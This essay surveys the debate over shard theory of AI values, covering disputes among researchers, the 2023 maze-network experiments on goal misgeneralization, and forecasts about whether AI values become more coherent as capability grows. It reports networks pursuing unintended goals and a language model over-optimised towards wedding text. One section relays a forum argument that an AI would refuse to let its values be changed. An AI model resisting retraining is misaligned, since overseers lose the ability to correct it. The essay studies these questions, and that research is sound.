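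In the discussion of the theses, Turner used an analogy to object to the claim that training on reward must produce agents that care about reward. Wolves with sniper rifles would have an enormous advantage over other wolves, but it doesn't follow that evolution will produce them, because no series of small mutations leads to them. The same caution applies to the claim that agentic shards must win because they would be better competitors, and to Wentworth's argument that selection should favour committees that nobody can exploit.

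Turner had described a more peaceful route to coherence two months before Chan's list. Late in the diamond story, the AI has one shard for acquiring diamonds, which is active in most situations, and another for looking at diamonds, which is active when some are nearby. The second shard sometimes makes the AI look at nearby diamonds and miss a brief chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. Acquiring the 100 first and looking afterwards would serve both shards better. Once the AI understands its own workings well enough to change them, its shards settle such conflicts in what Turner calls a "values handshake", leaving the AI with one utility function that is active everywhere. Turner later added that the story did not describe an AI that maximised only diamonds, which would be extremely hard to get.

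Takeover and bargaining would both make an AI more coherent, but the resulting values would differ. In a takeover, the losing shards' aims fade, while in a bargain they keep some weight in the final utility function. Chan expected agents to become more coherent over time if shard theory was right, but was unsure which route they would follow.

Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, doubted that anyone could say which values would survive. In an October 2022 reply to Turner, he gave the example of someone who loudly enjoys mocking an opposing group but feels faintly uneasy about it. Soares argued that the enjoyment won't necessarily win out on reflection just because it is stronger. Turner answered that an agent which mainly wants diamonds when it considers changing itself will reject changes it expects to lead to fewer diamonds.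 Turner's answer is plausible when one shard already dominates, but it doesn't help much when several are evenly matched. Soares's example is a problem for any forecast that, like the toy model, relies only on the strength of each shard.

The theory's founders also disagreed about whether minds made of shards would eventually maximise expected utility. Pope told AXRP about once expecting shards to make every trade that would benefit them, which would bring the whole system close to maximising expected utility. Pope gave up this view because the shards would need to predict future situations and which shards each would activate, and the computation could grow exponentially. In a later exchange with the writer Wei Dai, Turner still expected a wide range of minds made of shards to end up maximising expected utility, given enough time and ability to modify themselves.

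It is therefore hard to find a trend in coherence that the theory rules out. AI values that vary with the situation fit thesis 1, and values that become more uniform fit thesis 5. If nothing changes, a theorist can say that the agentic shards haven't gained control yet. Neither Chan's theses nor Turner's story gives a timescale in training steps, model size or years. Turner's handshake does require the AI to be able to understand and alter its own values. If a system's values became uniform before it had that ability, the handshake could not be the cause.

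Theses 1 and 5 together imply that an AI should not start with a single goal that it pursues everywhere and then break up into situational habits as it gets better at planning. A lasting fall in coherence during long training of an agent that chose its own situations would also count against thesis 5. Both predictions concern changes within one system, so thesis 5 does not directly imply that a larger model should be more coherent than a smaller one, although people later used it to explain that finding.

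### Could anything refute it?

In March 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who works on how goals form in AI systems, complained on LessWrong that shard theory was not a theory or even a hypothesis. He thought it mostly restated what sceptics of deep learning already assumed, that a neural network is just a set of heuristics. Turner replied that the sceptics pictured a collection of shallow statistical rules, whereas shards interlock and gradually build up into intelligence. The two views do differ on how a capable system works inside, but experiments that observe only its choices might not reveal the difference.

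Turner defended the theory's testability in an August 2022 comment on *Shard Theory* (Udell, 2022), an early overview. Experiments had found that people would obey cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. Turner attributed this to shards for deference and for keeping the social peace, which the man activates because similar situations reinforced them in the past. The theory predicts that a bright blue painting or a dog would not have the same effect, so it would be in doubt if ordinary people became especially deferential around chihuahuas.

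The example shows that the theory rules out some behavior once a person's history is known. But the obedience experiments were decades old, so the theory was explaining a known result rather than predicting a new one, and any ordinary account of learning by association would also predict deference to the man and not to the chihuahua. It is also easy to invent a suitable history for a person. If someone did defer to chihuahuas, a shard theorist could suppose that the person had learned in childhood to associate the dogs with a strict adult.

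In the AXRP interview, Pope acknowledged that most of shard theory's successes were things people already knew about human beings. Pope recalled an example from the original post, in which a careless theorist uses past rewards to explain why people are anxious around tall sunflowers. People have no such anxiety, and their rewards give no reason to expect it, so shard theory correctly leaves it out. Pope called this a retrodiction. Pope also counted the strong context dependence of current language models' values as a success, but those models already existed.

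Filan asked whether the theory implied that no future system would optimise for roughly the same thing in every context. Pope said yes, but allowed that someone might build such a system and find it useless. One language model, trained too hard to produce positive text, had steered every conversation towards a wedding party. When it couldn't, it ended the document and started a new one about a wedding party. Pope thus made a definite forecast about systems people would want to use, and an AI that pursued one aim everywhere but flexibly enough to be useful would refute it. The forecast is also in tension with thesis 5.

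In January 2023, a researcher in a training programme where Turner was a mentor tried to separate the theory's claims and judge each one. The researcher found falsifiable predictions about people but none about AIs trained by reinforcement, because "shard" seemed to be only a name for whatever such training strengthens. However, if the theory says that influences activate in situations like those where reward strengthened them, it is easier to test on an AI than on a person, because developers can record every reward an AI receives and train a second copy with different rewards. The tester still has to say in advance which situations count as alike. Chan noted that the theory had no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network, and suggested starting with small networks.

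The psychologist Geoffrey Miller challenged the theory's account of human values in 2022, arguing that many of them are highly heritable, which is surprising if people learn them from scratch. A defender of the theory replied in a related discussion that mathematical ability is also heritable, although evolution can hardly have hardwired mathematics. Genes could affect how quickly a brain region learns, or how its neurons initially connect. This is plausible, and if it's right, heritability alone can't refute thesis 9.

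Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts of AI development, thought shard theory was a big improvement on earlier models but objected that it left out the most important part, which was how rules such as "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" become shards that have beliefs and desires and negotiate with one another. Researchers already expected AI to start as a collection of heuristics and end as something like a rational agent, but they didn't know what would happen in between. Kokotajlo thought shard theory left the same gap in its account of how shards develop within an agent. Turner thought the gap was somewhat smaller, pointing to the baby who learns to turn around for the juice, but agreed that it was substantial.

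For forecasting, this gap is more damaging than the lack of a definition, because most of the changes in coherence worth predicting would happen in the missing middle stage, as reflexes turned into something that could plan. Ngo similarly thought the most interesting question was how rational agents emerge from collections of shards, and that Pope and Turner had neglected it in their eagerness to argue against the picture of an AI as an expected utility maximiser. Ngo preferred to think of a hierarchy in which simple heuristics combine into subagents that become more goal-directed towards the top, and traced the idea to Minsky's *The Society of Mind*.

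Other critics said that the theory's true claims were not new. One reviewer on LessWrong accepted most of the theory's claims but thought that almost all the true ones had appeared earlier, in neuroscience or in models of the mind as many agents, and that the new vocabulary made this older work harder to find. Another reader noticed that the bidding closely resembled an account of the lamprey, a parasitic fish whose brain chooses between fleeing, mating and tracking prey much as Sotala's 2019 model of the basal ganglia describes. This reader took the resemblance as a sign that shard theory was broadly right. The resemblance does make the mechanism more believable, but it also means that a successful forecast based on competing bids would support the older models too. Shard theory's more distinctive claims are that nearly all complex values come from learning within a lifetime, and that designers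 can steer this learning in an AI by choosing its rewards.

By the time of Ngo's complaint, Turner had largely stopped writing about the theory. In the March 2024 reply, Turner attributed this partly to burning out before getting past the introductory material, feeling unable to get many of the intuitions across, and being frustrated with people who said they had known it all already but didn't seem to understand it. Theoretical progress had also come to seem less important while Turner's basic suspicion that real trained systems develop several shards for different situations remained unconfirmed. Turner had decided to look for these shards experimentally, and later reported finding evidence of them in a network trained to solve mazes.

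## The maze experiments of 2023 and the predictions recorded in advance

Turner used a maze network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained for *Goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning* (2022), a study of AI systems that competently pursue unintended goals. The network steers a mouse that starts in the bottom-left corner of a maze and looks for cheese. Its input is a small picture of the whole maze from above, and it has no memory, so each move depends only on the current picture. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares in the top-right corner, and the network received a reward when the mouse reached it. By the end of training, the mouse found the cheese almost every time.

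When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and headed for the top-right corner. In early 2023, Turner and several trainees in an AI safety programme tried to find out what determined where the mouse went. Their paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), concludes that the network controlling the mouse has several goals and that the one it pursues depends on the maze.

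### The questionnaire

The team members privately recorded predictions as they worked. Around the start of March 2023, when they had finished the first experiments but published nothing, Turner (username TurnTrout) posted a questionnaire, *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, inviting readers to make their own predictions. Turner promised to release the results whether or not they confirmed the team's hunches, and to post the team's answers in a later retrospective. The first results appeared on 11 March. Neither the retrospective nor the team's answers have been found.

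The public record from before the results therefore shows what outsiders expected, while the team's expectations are known mainly from its later remarks. Turner recalled predicting that the mouse would tend to go to the top-right region and then look for cheese, because training had most strongly reinforced cheese-seeking there. Shard theory had also led Turner to propose, before the project began, a test of whether the straight-line distance to the cheese mattered separately from the length of the path. Both predictions name a context and derive it from past rewards, which is more than most of the theory's earlier claims did. But the dates rest on Turner's word, and Turner had watched videos of the mouse before running any experiments, when it was already known that the mouse sometimes chose the corner.

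Four people gave figures for the most important item on the questionnaire, which was about what the network had inside it. They had to divide 100% between a single objective that it planned towards, several contextually activated goals, and something weirder than either.

| Forecaster | Single objective | Several contextual goals | Something weirder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | No figure | 99% |
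| B | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| D | 80% | 15% | 5% |

Only B rated "several goals" the most likely answer, and the three complete sets of figures average about a third for each option. A confident forecast of several goals would therefore have run a real risk of being wrong. But nobody had specified how to tell several goals from something weirder, and A declined to give a probability for "several goals" because it depended on the definition.

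Respondents agreed much more closely on a related question, whether the team would conclude that the network combined at least two sub-policies, one roughly pursuing the cheese and the other the corner. All five people who gave a figure put the probability between 60% and 85%, so finding two such tendencies was no special success for shard theory. Under the question's wording, the team would also judge the answer itself, and A replied that the team could conclude what it wanted.

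C also answered more detailed questions about behaviour, and gave a 90% chance that the mouse would be more likely to take the cheese when the cheese was closer to the top-right corner in a straight line. C gave a 73% chance of a similar effect for the number of steps between the cheese and the point where the mouse has to choose, and 70% for the straight-line distance between them. The team later reported all three effects. But C thought it unlikely that the network had several contextual goals, so one could forecast the behaviour well without accepting shard theory's explanation of it.

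Another respondent, who gave no figures for the three-way question, expected the mouse to head for the top right unless it came within about five squares of the cheese. This person thought straight-line distance would matter and path length would not, because of how this type of network processes images. The respondent had already talked to the team about its results, so the forecast was not fully independent.

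One reader asked whether the team had also written down what it would expect if its assumptions were false. The reader pointed out that without such a record, someone whose prediction fails can explain away the error and keep their preferred assumptions.

### When the mouse chose the cheese

In a first batch of test mazes, the mouse reached the cheese 69.1% of the time. Many mazes are uninformative about its goals because the cheese lies on the way to the corner. The informative ones have a "decision square", a fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. For a later analysis, the team generated 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had such a fork and cheese outside the training region. Always predicting that the mouse would reach the cheese was correct for 71.4% of these mazes.

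Mini and colleagues tried to improve the predictions with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. They tested 11 features of the mazes, mostly distances, and six of them individually beat 71.4%. But many of the features measured nearly the same thing, and a regression can then give one feature a large positive weight and its near-duplicate a large negative one, so that neither weight means much. The team therefore repeated the regression on 2,000 random divisions of the data and kept only the three features whose weights did not change sign. Together, these three predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time.

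| Feature | Weight | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from cheese to top-right square | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Steps from fork to cheese | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Straight-line distance from fork to cheese | −0.516 | 81.7% |

The negative weights mean that the mouse was less likely to get the cheese when these distances were greater. The first feature matters most. In one maze the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese fairly near the corner, while in another it ignores cheese two squares away because the corner is far off. The team also looked at 13 networks, including the main one, that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in regions of different sizes, and the first feature's weight was negative in all of them. Shard theory would lead one to expect this result, since training had only rewarded reaching cheese near the corner, but so would the view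 that networks work best on inputs like those they were trained on.

The effect of the number of steps could come from accumulated errors. The network chooses its moves partly at random, so a longer path gives it more chances to go wrong. If each move were correct 98% of the time, the mouse would complete a path of 5 steps 90% of the time but a path of 20 steps only 67% of the time, even with the same goal. To test this explanation, the team edited mazes by hand to make the path to the cheese longer while keeping the straight-line distances the same. The mouse became less likely to make even the first move towards the cheese, so accumulated errors do not seem to fully explain the effect.

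The evidence for the third feature is weaker. Straight-line distance and number of steps from the fork to the cheese had a correlation of 0.886, so their effects are hard to separate. Removing straight-line distance lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points in the main batch but did not lower it in a second batch of 10,000 runs. Its weight was zero in three of the 13 networks and positive in one, although these regressions used only about 550 mazes each. Turner later regretted making it a headline result. Mini and colleagues still say in the main text of their October paper that visual closeness activates the pursuit of cheese, but they are more cautious in the appendix.

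The team's first analysis had included a fourth feature, the distance from the fork to the training region. The team expected the mouse to choose the cheese less often when this distance was greater, because the situation would be less like those in which it had been rewarded. The regression gave the opposite result. A reader remarked that this was natural if the mouse was less inclined to go to the corner when the corner was further away. The team eventually dismissed the effect as a statistical artefact, because its sign depended on which other features were in the regression. That was probably right, but it meant that the team's account left out an effect opposite to the one expected from shard theory.

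### Whether one utility function could fit

The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese got so much attention because a simple utility function doesn't depend on it. Suppose the mouse values the cheese at 10 and the corner at 6, and each step of delay multiplies the value by 0.9. If the corner is 12 steps from the fork, going there is worth 6 × 0.9¹² = 1.69. Cheese 8 steps away is worth 10 × 0.9⁸ = 4.30, so the mouse should fetch it. Cheese 20 steps away is worth only 1.22, so the mouse should go to the corner. This is true even if those 20 steps lead around a long wall and the cheese is just two squares from the fork in a straight line, because the mouse can't walk through walls. If the mouse is nonetheless more likely to go for the cheese when the straight-line distance is short, its choices don't come from fixed values discounted by time.

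However, the two better-supported effects are compatible with a slightly more elaborate utility function. Cheese could be worth less the further it is from the corner, with the usual discount for each step. This preference would be odd, but the mouse could have it in every maze. The team accepted that some simple but clever utility function might predict the behaviour well, though it doubted that one would. It argued that no reasonable utility function could describe the mouse perfectly, so the question was which description was the better approximation.

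If the straight-line effect is real too, a defender of a single utility function can let the value of the cheese depend on its straight-line distance from the fork. The fork is fixed, so this value would not change as the mouse walked. Like putting the editor and the beginner into the outcomes in the novelist example, this keeps a single utility function but makes it less natural. Alternatively, the pull of the cheese could depend on the mouse's current position. The mouse's priorities would then change along the way, and it would not be coherent in the sense of pursuing one goal over time. The regressions can't distinguish these possibilities because they use only one outcome per maze. The team suspected that the mouse's priorities did shift. Its plots of the network's preferred move from every square included a maze where the mouse headed for the top right from a square only three above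 the cheese, but the team did not test the suspicion systematically.

### Interventions inside the network

The team also changed the network's internal activity while it was running. About halfway through, the network represents the maze as 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. The team found 11 channels in which high values marked the location of the cheese. In one of these, channel 55, the team raised a single number out of the 32,768 at that stage, and the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the matching part of the maze.

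This control was limited. One respondent to the questionnaire had been 75% confident that the team would not find an easy way to send the mouse to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes at least a third of the time. Turner later guessed, without calculating the rates, that editing about 11 values would work about half the time for the top left and 14% of the time for the bottom right. Placing real cheese on a square also attracted the mouse more reliably than editing all 11 channels did, so other parts of the network must track the cheese.

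To check what the 11 channels did, Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' activations with those recorded in a different maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels mostly carry information about where the cheese is, but also some other information that affects the mouse's choices.

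Another intervention used a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations on a maze with the cheese and on the same maze without it. The team calculated the vector with the mouse at its starting square, then subtracted it at every later step. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of moving towards the cheese at the fork fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and the mouse usually headed for the top right instead. Adding the vector did nothing. This makes sense if the vector represents the presence of cheese at a particular location, because the network's input already showed the cheese, but it is odd if the vector represents how strongly the network pursues cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only when the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first.

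A reader asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese was. Turner replied that "motivation" was shorthand for whatever part of the computation attracts the mouse to a target, and that any motivation must consist of parts that don't look like motivation. This is a reasonable view of how networks work, but it weakens the result as evidence for shards. A network with the single fixed goal of reaching cheese would also need to represent where the cheese was, and editing that representation would misdirect the mouse in the same way. The better evidence for a second goal is that the mouse still navigated competently towards the top right when the cheese vector was subtracted.

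Turner's team had expected at least a cheese goal and a corner goal, and at first treated mazes that didn't fit as exceptions. In some of these, the mouse settled well below the top-right region. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a student project on the same network, also notes that the mouse very occasionally gets stuck somewhere unexpected. Turner's team concluded that there were more than two shards. This may be true, but the team fitted this explanation to the results afterward, and finding a third shard could not have contradicted a forecast of "at least" two.

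A later follow-up, also by a student, studied contextual activation directly. It used mazes with no inner walls and compared the network's preferred moves with and without cheese. Without cheese, the mouse preferred the top-right corner only when it was near an edge or a corner, and had no clear direction in the middle. Adding cheese changed the mouse's preferred moves near it but hardly affected them farther away. The effect of cheese on the network's internal values also shrank with distance, and was much smaller once the mouse was about four squares away along the diagonal.

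The student had expected that when the mouse was far from the cheese, the network's later layers would no longer carry information about the cheese. To test this, the student trained simple classifiers to tell from each layer's activity whether the maze contained cheese. The classifiers were perfect in most layers and still 90% accurate at the stage that chooses the move, so the prediction about where the cheese's influence would switch off failed. The results still fit the idea of a shard fairly well, because the network detected distant cheese throughout its layers but acted on it mainly when it was near. However, the network had not been trained on open mazes like these, and the study used only one size of maze.

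### From a maze to AI values

The experiments refute the strong view that training must give a network a goal that would have earned full reward. Turner pointed out that "go to the top-right region" is not such a goal, since the mouse could get there and still miss the cheese. If training reliably selected for reward-maximising goals, the mouse should have learned to pursue the cheese itself. Another commenter doubted that anyone held such an extreme view, and most researchers already expected a network's built-in tendencies to affect what it learns.

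Mini and colleagues also suggest that networks like this one may be well understood as pursuing multiple context-dependent goals. A single network can show that this is possible but not how often it happens, and the team chose this one because it was already known to misgeneralise. In related networks trained with the cheese in the very corner, or in a two-by-two-square region, the mouse did not pursue cheese outside the top-right region, so the number of goals that appeared depended on where the cheese was placed in training. Some readers of the regression results offered to bet that a more capable network, or a small change to the training, would produce a mouse that simply went for the cheese.

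A convolutional network like this one combines neighbouring points in a picture, so information spreads only a little further with each layer. Halfway through the network, a point in the corner of the picture can affect only 25 of the 256 positions in a channel. Cheese that looks close therefore has an advantage that may have nothing to do with how training reinforced the network. Language models don't have this restriction because they can connect distant parts of a text directly.

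Some findings may not extend even to other game-playing networks. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extends the maze work to an agent with several things to collect. It found no channels that specialised in particular targets, and a further check indicated that this was a genuine property of the network. The agent seemed to choose its target by marking out regions of the maze with strongly negative values, which became much more positive as it collected things. If shards exist in larger systems, there is no reason to expect anything as convenient as a cheese channel.

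The maze network also has no memory and cannot examine or change itself, so experiments on it could not test Turner's "values handshake" or a shard's ability to suppress its rivals over long periods. They did allow an unusually clear comparison between behaviour and training history, because the experimenters knew where every reward had come from and could measure in squares how far a new situation was from the old ones. Nobody has an equally obvious way to measure how far a conversation about a bereavement is from the conversations in which a language model was rewarded for being kind.

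## Forecasts from 2023 on whether values unify as systems grow more capable

Turner's team studied small networks whose abilities stayed fixed after training, so the maze results don't show what happens to a system's values as it becomes more capable. Thesis 5 of shard theory implied that a few agentic shards would eventually take over, but it gave no timescale. During 2023 several people made more definite forecasts, and they disagreed even about whether values would become more or less unified. All of them wrote more than a year before the 2025 finding that larger language models have more coherent preferences.

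### Smarter and messier

In an essay dated 9 March 2023, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then a senior researcher at Google Brain, argued that "the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behavior tends to be." Sohl-Dickstein reasoned that acting only to maximise a utility function is an extremely strong constraint on a system, and that more intelligent systems are also more complex, which should make the constraint harder to satisfy.

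Transitivity becomes a much stronger requirement as the number of options grows. With three options, three quarters of the possible patterns of pairwise choices are transitive, meaning that they fit a single ranking. With five, only 120 of 1,024 are, or 12%, and with ten, the share is about one in ten million. A system that made each choice arbitrarily would therefore have almost no chance of fitting a single ranking over a wide range of options. But trained systems don't choose arbitrarily, and one that based every choice on the same internal score would be transitive however many options it had. Coherence over many options therefore needs a cause, but these counts don't establish whether training supplies one.

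Sohl-Dickstein also ran a survey. According to a later summary by the AI company Anthropic, experts ranked animals, people, organisations and machine learning models by intelligence and, independently, by coherence, and tended to judge the smarter entities less coherent. They placed a single ant near the coherent end and a human near the incoherent end. *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a summary posted on LessWrong, concludes that building artificial general intelligence is unlikely to result in superhuman pursuit of the wrong goal.

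The survey is weak evidence for a forecast about AI. Jakub points out in *Notes on "The hot mess theory of AI misalignment"* that the respondents were Sohl-Dickstein's friends. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* adds that the questions mixed at least two notions of coherence. The commenter still thought the judgments reflected something real, and agreed that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, despite being far more capable.

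Another reader objected to the essay's proposed measures of coherence for future work. For a machine learning model, coherence would mean robustness to changes in its environment. For an animal it would mean spending all its resources on survival, and for an organisation, spending them on its stated mission. Humans adapt better than any other animal, so they would do well on the first measure and badly on the second. The reader thought it was a mistake to fix the goal in advance instead of asking what the entity is pursuing. Someone who gave up a family and a safe income to write novels for forty years would look incoherent by the animal measure, even though few people pursue one aim so steadily.

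An ant and a company also differ in much besides intelligence, so comparing them is weak evidence about what happens when engineers make one kind of system smarter. The forecast is still testable, since it would be wrong if more capable AI systems undermined their own goals less often than weaker ones on comparable tasks. Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, tested a version of the idea on language models in 2026.

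The hot mess forecast and shard theory both expect a capable AI to lack a single fixed goal, but the forecast does not depend on shard theory. An AI that was always blunt with editors and always gentle with beginners would fit shard theory very well, but it would not be a hot mess, because it would behave consistently within each context. Jakub questioned whether either kind of incoherence would make AI safe, arguing that a system's influence on its environment matters more. An AI with a different aim in each of five settings could do a great deal of damage in all five.

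### Would you take the pill?

In spring 2023 a writer on LessWrong used shard theory to argue that trained systems will not converge on strong coherence. The first of the argument's two premises is that capable systems get context-dependent values. People don't know how to write an intelligent program by hand, and could not even have written one that recognised images as well as AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. Instead they search for such programs with methods like gradient descent, which adjusts a network in small steps to improve its performance. Natural selection is a similar search. The writer thought such searches produce systems that repeat the kinds of computation that accompanied good performance in the past, and that these systems have "malleable" values, with no permanent final goals.

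The second premise is that a system with malleable values won't choose to replace them with a single fixed goal. The writer asked readers whether they would take a pill that turned them into an expected utility maximiser, and answered with an emphatic no. The change would destroy most of what a person currently cares about. An AI with malleable values would have the same reason to refuse, and perhaps also to avoid building a successor with one fixed goal. The writer concluded that more selection or scaling would not make such systems converge on strong coherence.

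The pill may be less frightening than it sounds, because a utility function can be as complicated as the person who has it. If the pill kept every value and trade-off a person endorses, and removed only the preference cycles that let others exploit the person, refusing it would be much harder to justify. This is close to Turner's "values handshake", in which each shard keeps some weight in the final utility function. The thought experiment shows only that people would refuse to care about just one simple thing.

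The second premise also covers only changes that a system chooses for itself. Developers can keep training an AI without asking it, and if further training favoured more uniform values, the AI's reluctance to change might make no difference.

The best reply in the discussion argued that a mind could become coherent gradually. If some parts of a mind happen to cooperate towards a stable result while others work against each other, the cooperating parts will get what they are after more efficiently, so coherence can spread from a small start. The commenter thought that humans were already more coherent than other animals and asked why the trend should stop with us.

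The same commenter then asked about ordinary pills rather than a single drastic one. The writer had mentioned being willing to take something to weaken a sex drive that interfered with values they endorsed on reflection, and the commenter pointed out that this would make the writer more coherent. If most of the value-changing pills that people would willingly take also make them more coherent, a long series of pills could leave them with values that nobody would have agreed to adopt in one step.

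The writer answered that the commenter had ignored how context works in shard theory. Shards, even those that cooperate, have different weights in different situations, so the writer saw no fixed set of weights from which to build one utility function, even after unlimited reflection. This describes the starting point well, but it assumes that the weights would keep varying as the system changed, which is the point in dispute. The commenter's argument also has a gap, because a person might stop taking pills once they had removed the drives they disliked and still have dozens of values left.

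Scoring this forecast requires distinguishing between moving towards strong coherence and converging on it. Suppose four successively larger models rank the options in a pair the same way in two contexts for 60%, 75%, 80% and 81% of pairs. Coherence across contexts rises with each model but seems to level off well short of 100%. All four results are compatible with the forecast, but a rise to 99% would be hard to reconcile with it.

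### The mouse and GPT-4

At about the same time, a dispute began under the post where Peli Grietzer, with help from Turner, had presented the regressions on the maze network. A LessWrong user called Max H thought the network was too weak to reveal much about smarter agents. Max H predicted that as performance improved, treating the mouse as a cheese-finder would become both simpler and more accurate than describing it in terms of shards. They also made a prediction they called stronger but less concrete, that the "consequentialist" view would begin to predict behavior better than the shard view at or even below human-level ability, and not only in mazes.

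A member of the maze team, probably Turner, replied that the broader prediction was wrong and offered to bet on it. The team member wrote that shards already predicted the behaviour of both humans and GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released that March, better than the consequentialist view did. The claim about humans directly contradicts Max H's forecast, since humans have human-level ability by definition.

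The two sides partly meant different things by "consequentialist". The team member thought that an agent made of shards could base its decisions on their expected consequences, but doubted that capable agents would search for the best way to achieve a single objective that stayed the same in every situation. An AI that planned carefully to keep an editor well informed and just as carefully to keep a beginner happy would be consequentialist in the first sense only.

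Forecasters also may not have had the same system in mind. In *A decade of lurking, a month of posting*, a review of early contributions to the forum, Max H complained that many writers expected near-future AI systems to look like the networks researchers were then studying. Max H thought most of the agency in these future systems would come from a small amount of code that chained together many calls to a language model. If so, GPT-4 could have context-dependent values while a larger system built from it pursued one goal.

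Neither side said how to score the bet, but the novelist example suggests a way. An experimenter could fit a single utility function to a model's choices when the reader is an editor, then use it to predict the model's choices when the reader is a beginner. The function would get every pair wrong if the model reversed its ranking, and every pair right if the ranking stayed the same, in which case there would be no need for shards. To do better than the single function, a shard theorist would have to set the weights for beginners before seeing those choices, presumably from the model's training. Without an agreed test of human-level ability, the broad bet also had no due date.

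The discussion of the mouse was much more precise. Max H proposed training DreamerV3 on the same mazes. DreamerV3 is a reinforcement learning algorithm with one network that learns to model the environment, a second that estimates future reward and a third that picks the moves. Unlike the original mouse, it has a memory. The rules for placing the cheese would stay the same, and the score to beat was the original network's 69.1%.

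Max H was willing to bet at even odds that DreamerV3 would get the cheese more than 90% of the time, and gave it about a 20% chance of exceeding 99%. The team member would have been "somewhat surprised" by the first result and "very surprised" by the second, but would not have been more surprised if the mouse only beat 69%. If "somewhat surprised" meant a probability of 20%, both sides would have expected to profit from a bet on the first result priced at 35%. The team member offered to read about the algorithm and return with odds the following week, but the thread ends before any were posted.

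Nobody appears to have published the DreamerV3 run. The closest later work is *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which studies a training method intended to prevent unintended goals. It includes a new version of the cheese maze, with a fixed size and randomly placed blocks. Its results would not settle the wager on the terms Max H proposed.

Max H got one smaller prediction right. Langosco and colleagues had also trained a network with the cheese anywhere in a 15-by-15 region, in mazes of at most 25 by 25 squares. Max H, evidently unaware that the result was already published, guessed that this network would find the cheese more than 95% of the time. The team member confirmed the guess with a graph from the original paper. Both agreed that it was not much of a test, because in many mazes a region that size covers every square. The team member had still found a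 few videos in which even this mouse went elsewhere, apparently up and to the right.

Max H and the team member came closest to agreement on how to get a mouse that simply wants cheese. Max H suggested scattering the 25 possible cheese squares at random through the maze instead of putting them all in one corner. The team member thought this had a good chance of producing something closer to a cheese shard active everywhere. Shard theory also predicts more uniform values in this case, provided that the rewards come in varied enough situations. If a more capable system had also had more varied training, its values might therefore be more uniform because of either its capability or its training, and an experimenter would have to vary the two separately to find out which.

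The team member also said that the DreamerV3 result would do little to strengthen or weaken shard theory as applied to language models, because those models improve mainly through more data and parameters. That is reasonable, but it means the only numerical bet tested very little of the theory.

### A committee that signs contracts

*Why Not Subagents?*, which Wentworth wrote with David Lorell in June 2023, withdraws a central claim of his 2019 essay, that a committee with vetoes could have gaps in its preferences without being worse off. Soares objected that the members could sign contracts with each other as well as accept or refuse trades. Such contracts would tend to close the gaps, and the committee would come to act like a single utility maximiser.

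In the essay's example, John and David share a pizza and get a few random offers to change its topping. Both like plain cheese least and sausage best, but they disagree about the toppings in between.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

If they have mushroom, John vetoes a change to anchovy. If they have anchovy, David vetoes a change to pepperoni. Yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. So before any offers arrive, John promises to allow the first change and David promises to allow the second.

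Whether this helps them both depends on which offers are likely. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they will have a mushroom pizza and be offered anchovy, and an 80% chance that they will have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. If both give up their vetoes completely, David will probably lose an anchovy pizza and get little in return. The essay's solution is to make part of the contract random. John always gives up his veto, but David gives up his only if a random draw at signing, with a one-in-four chance, requires it.

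| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0% | 20% | 80% | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| David does so with probability ¼ | 0% | 80% | 20% | 2.8 | 1.4 |

The contract uses a quarter because that keeps the chance of anchovy at 80%. It adds 20 percentage points of anchovy in the cases that used to end with mushroom, so David must give up 20 points elsewhere, which is a quarter of 80. The only overall change is that a 20% chance of mushroom becomes a 20% chance of pepperoni, which both prefer. Each gains 0.2 on average.

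A contract of this kind can help whenever an agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. The essay calls such preferences strongly incomplete. Thornley's choice between the egg and the album is an example if adding a dollar to the egg doesn't settle it. The agent prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone, but has no preference between the album and either of them. Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent whose preferences are not strongly incomplete already behaves like a utility maximiser, except that it may refuse to swap options of equal value. So as long as the agent's preferences remain strongly incomplete, its members have a reason to sign another contract.

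The essay lists several weaknesses in its own argument. John and David ignore the future when they consider each trade, but sign a contract purely for the sake of the future. That would make sense if a designer, evolution or gradient descent had shaped their preferences beforehand. They must also roughly agree on which offers are likely, or there may be no probability that suits them both. They also might not agree on how to divide the gains.

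The most serious objection is that an agent can avoid the loss without closing the gap. A formal reply on LessWrong made this case in August 2023, and its author later explained that *Why Not Subagents?* goes wrong by assuming an agent that looks only one step ahead and keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative. For example, an agent with the committee's preferences might have a mushroom pizza and know that it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, but not mushroom for pepperoni directly. If it compares whole plans, it won't keep the mushroom, because it prefers pepperoni and can get it. It can make both swaps and still have no preference between pepperoni and anchovy.

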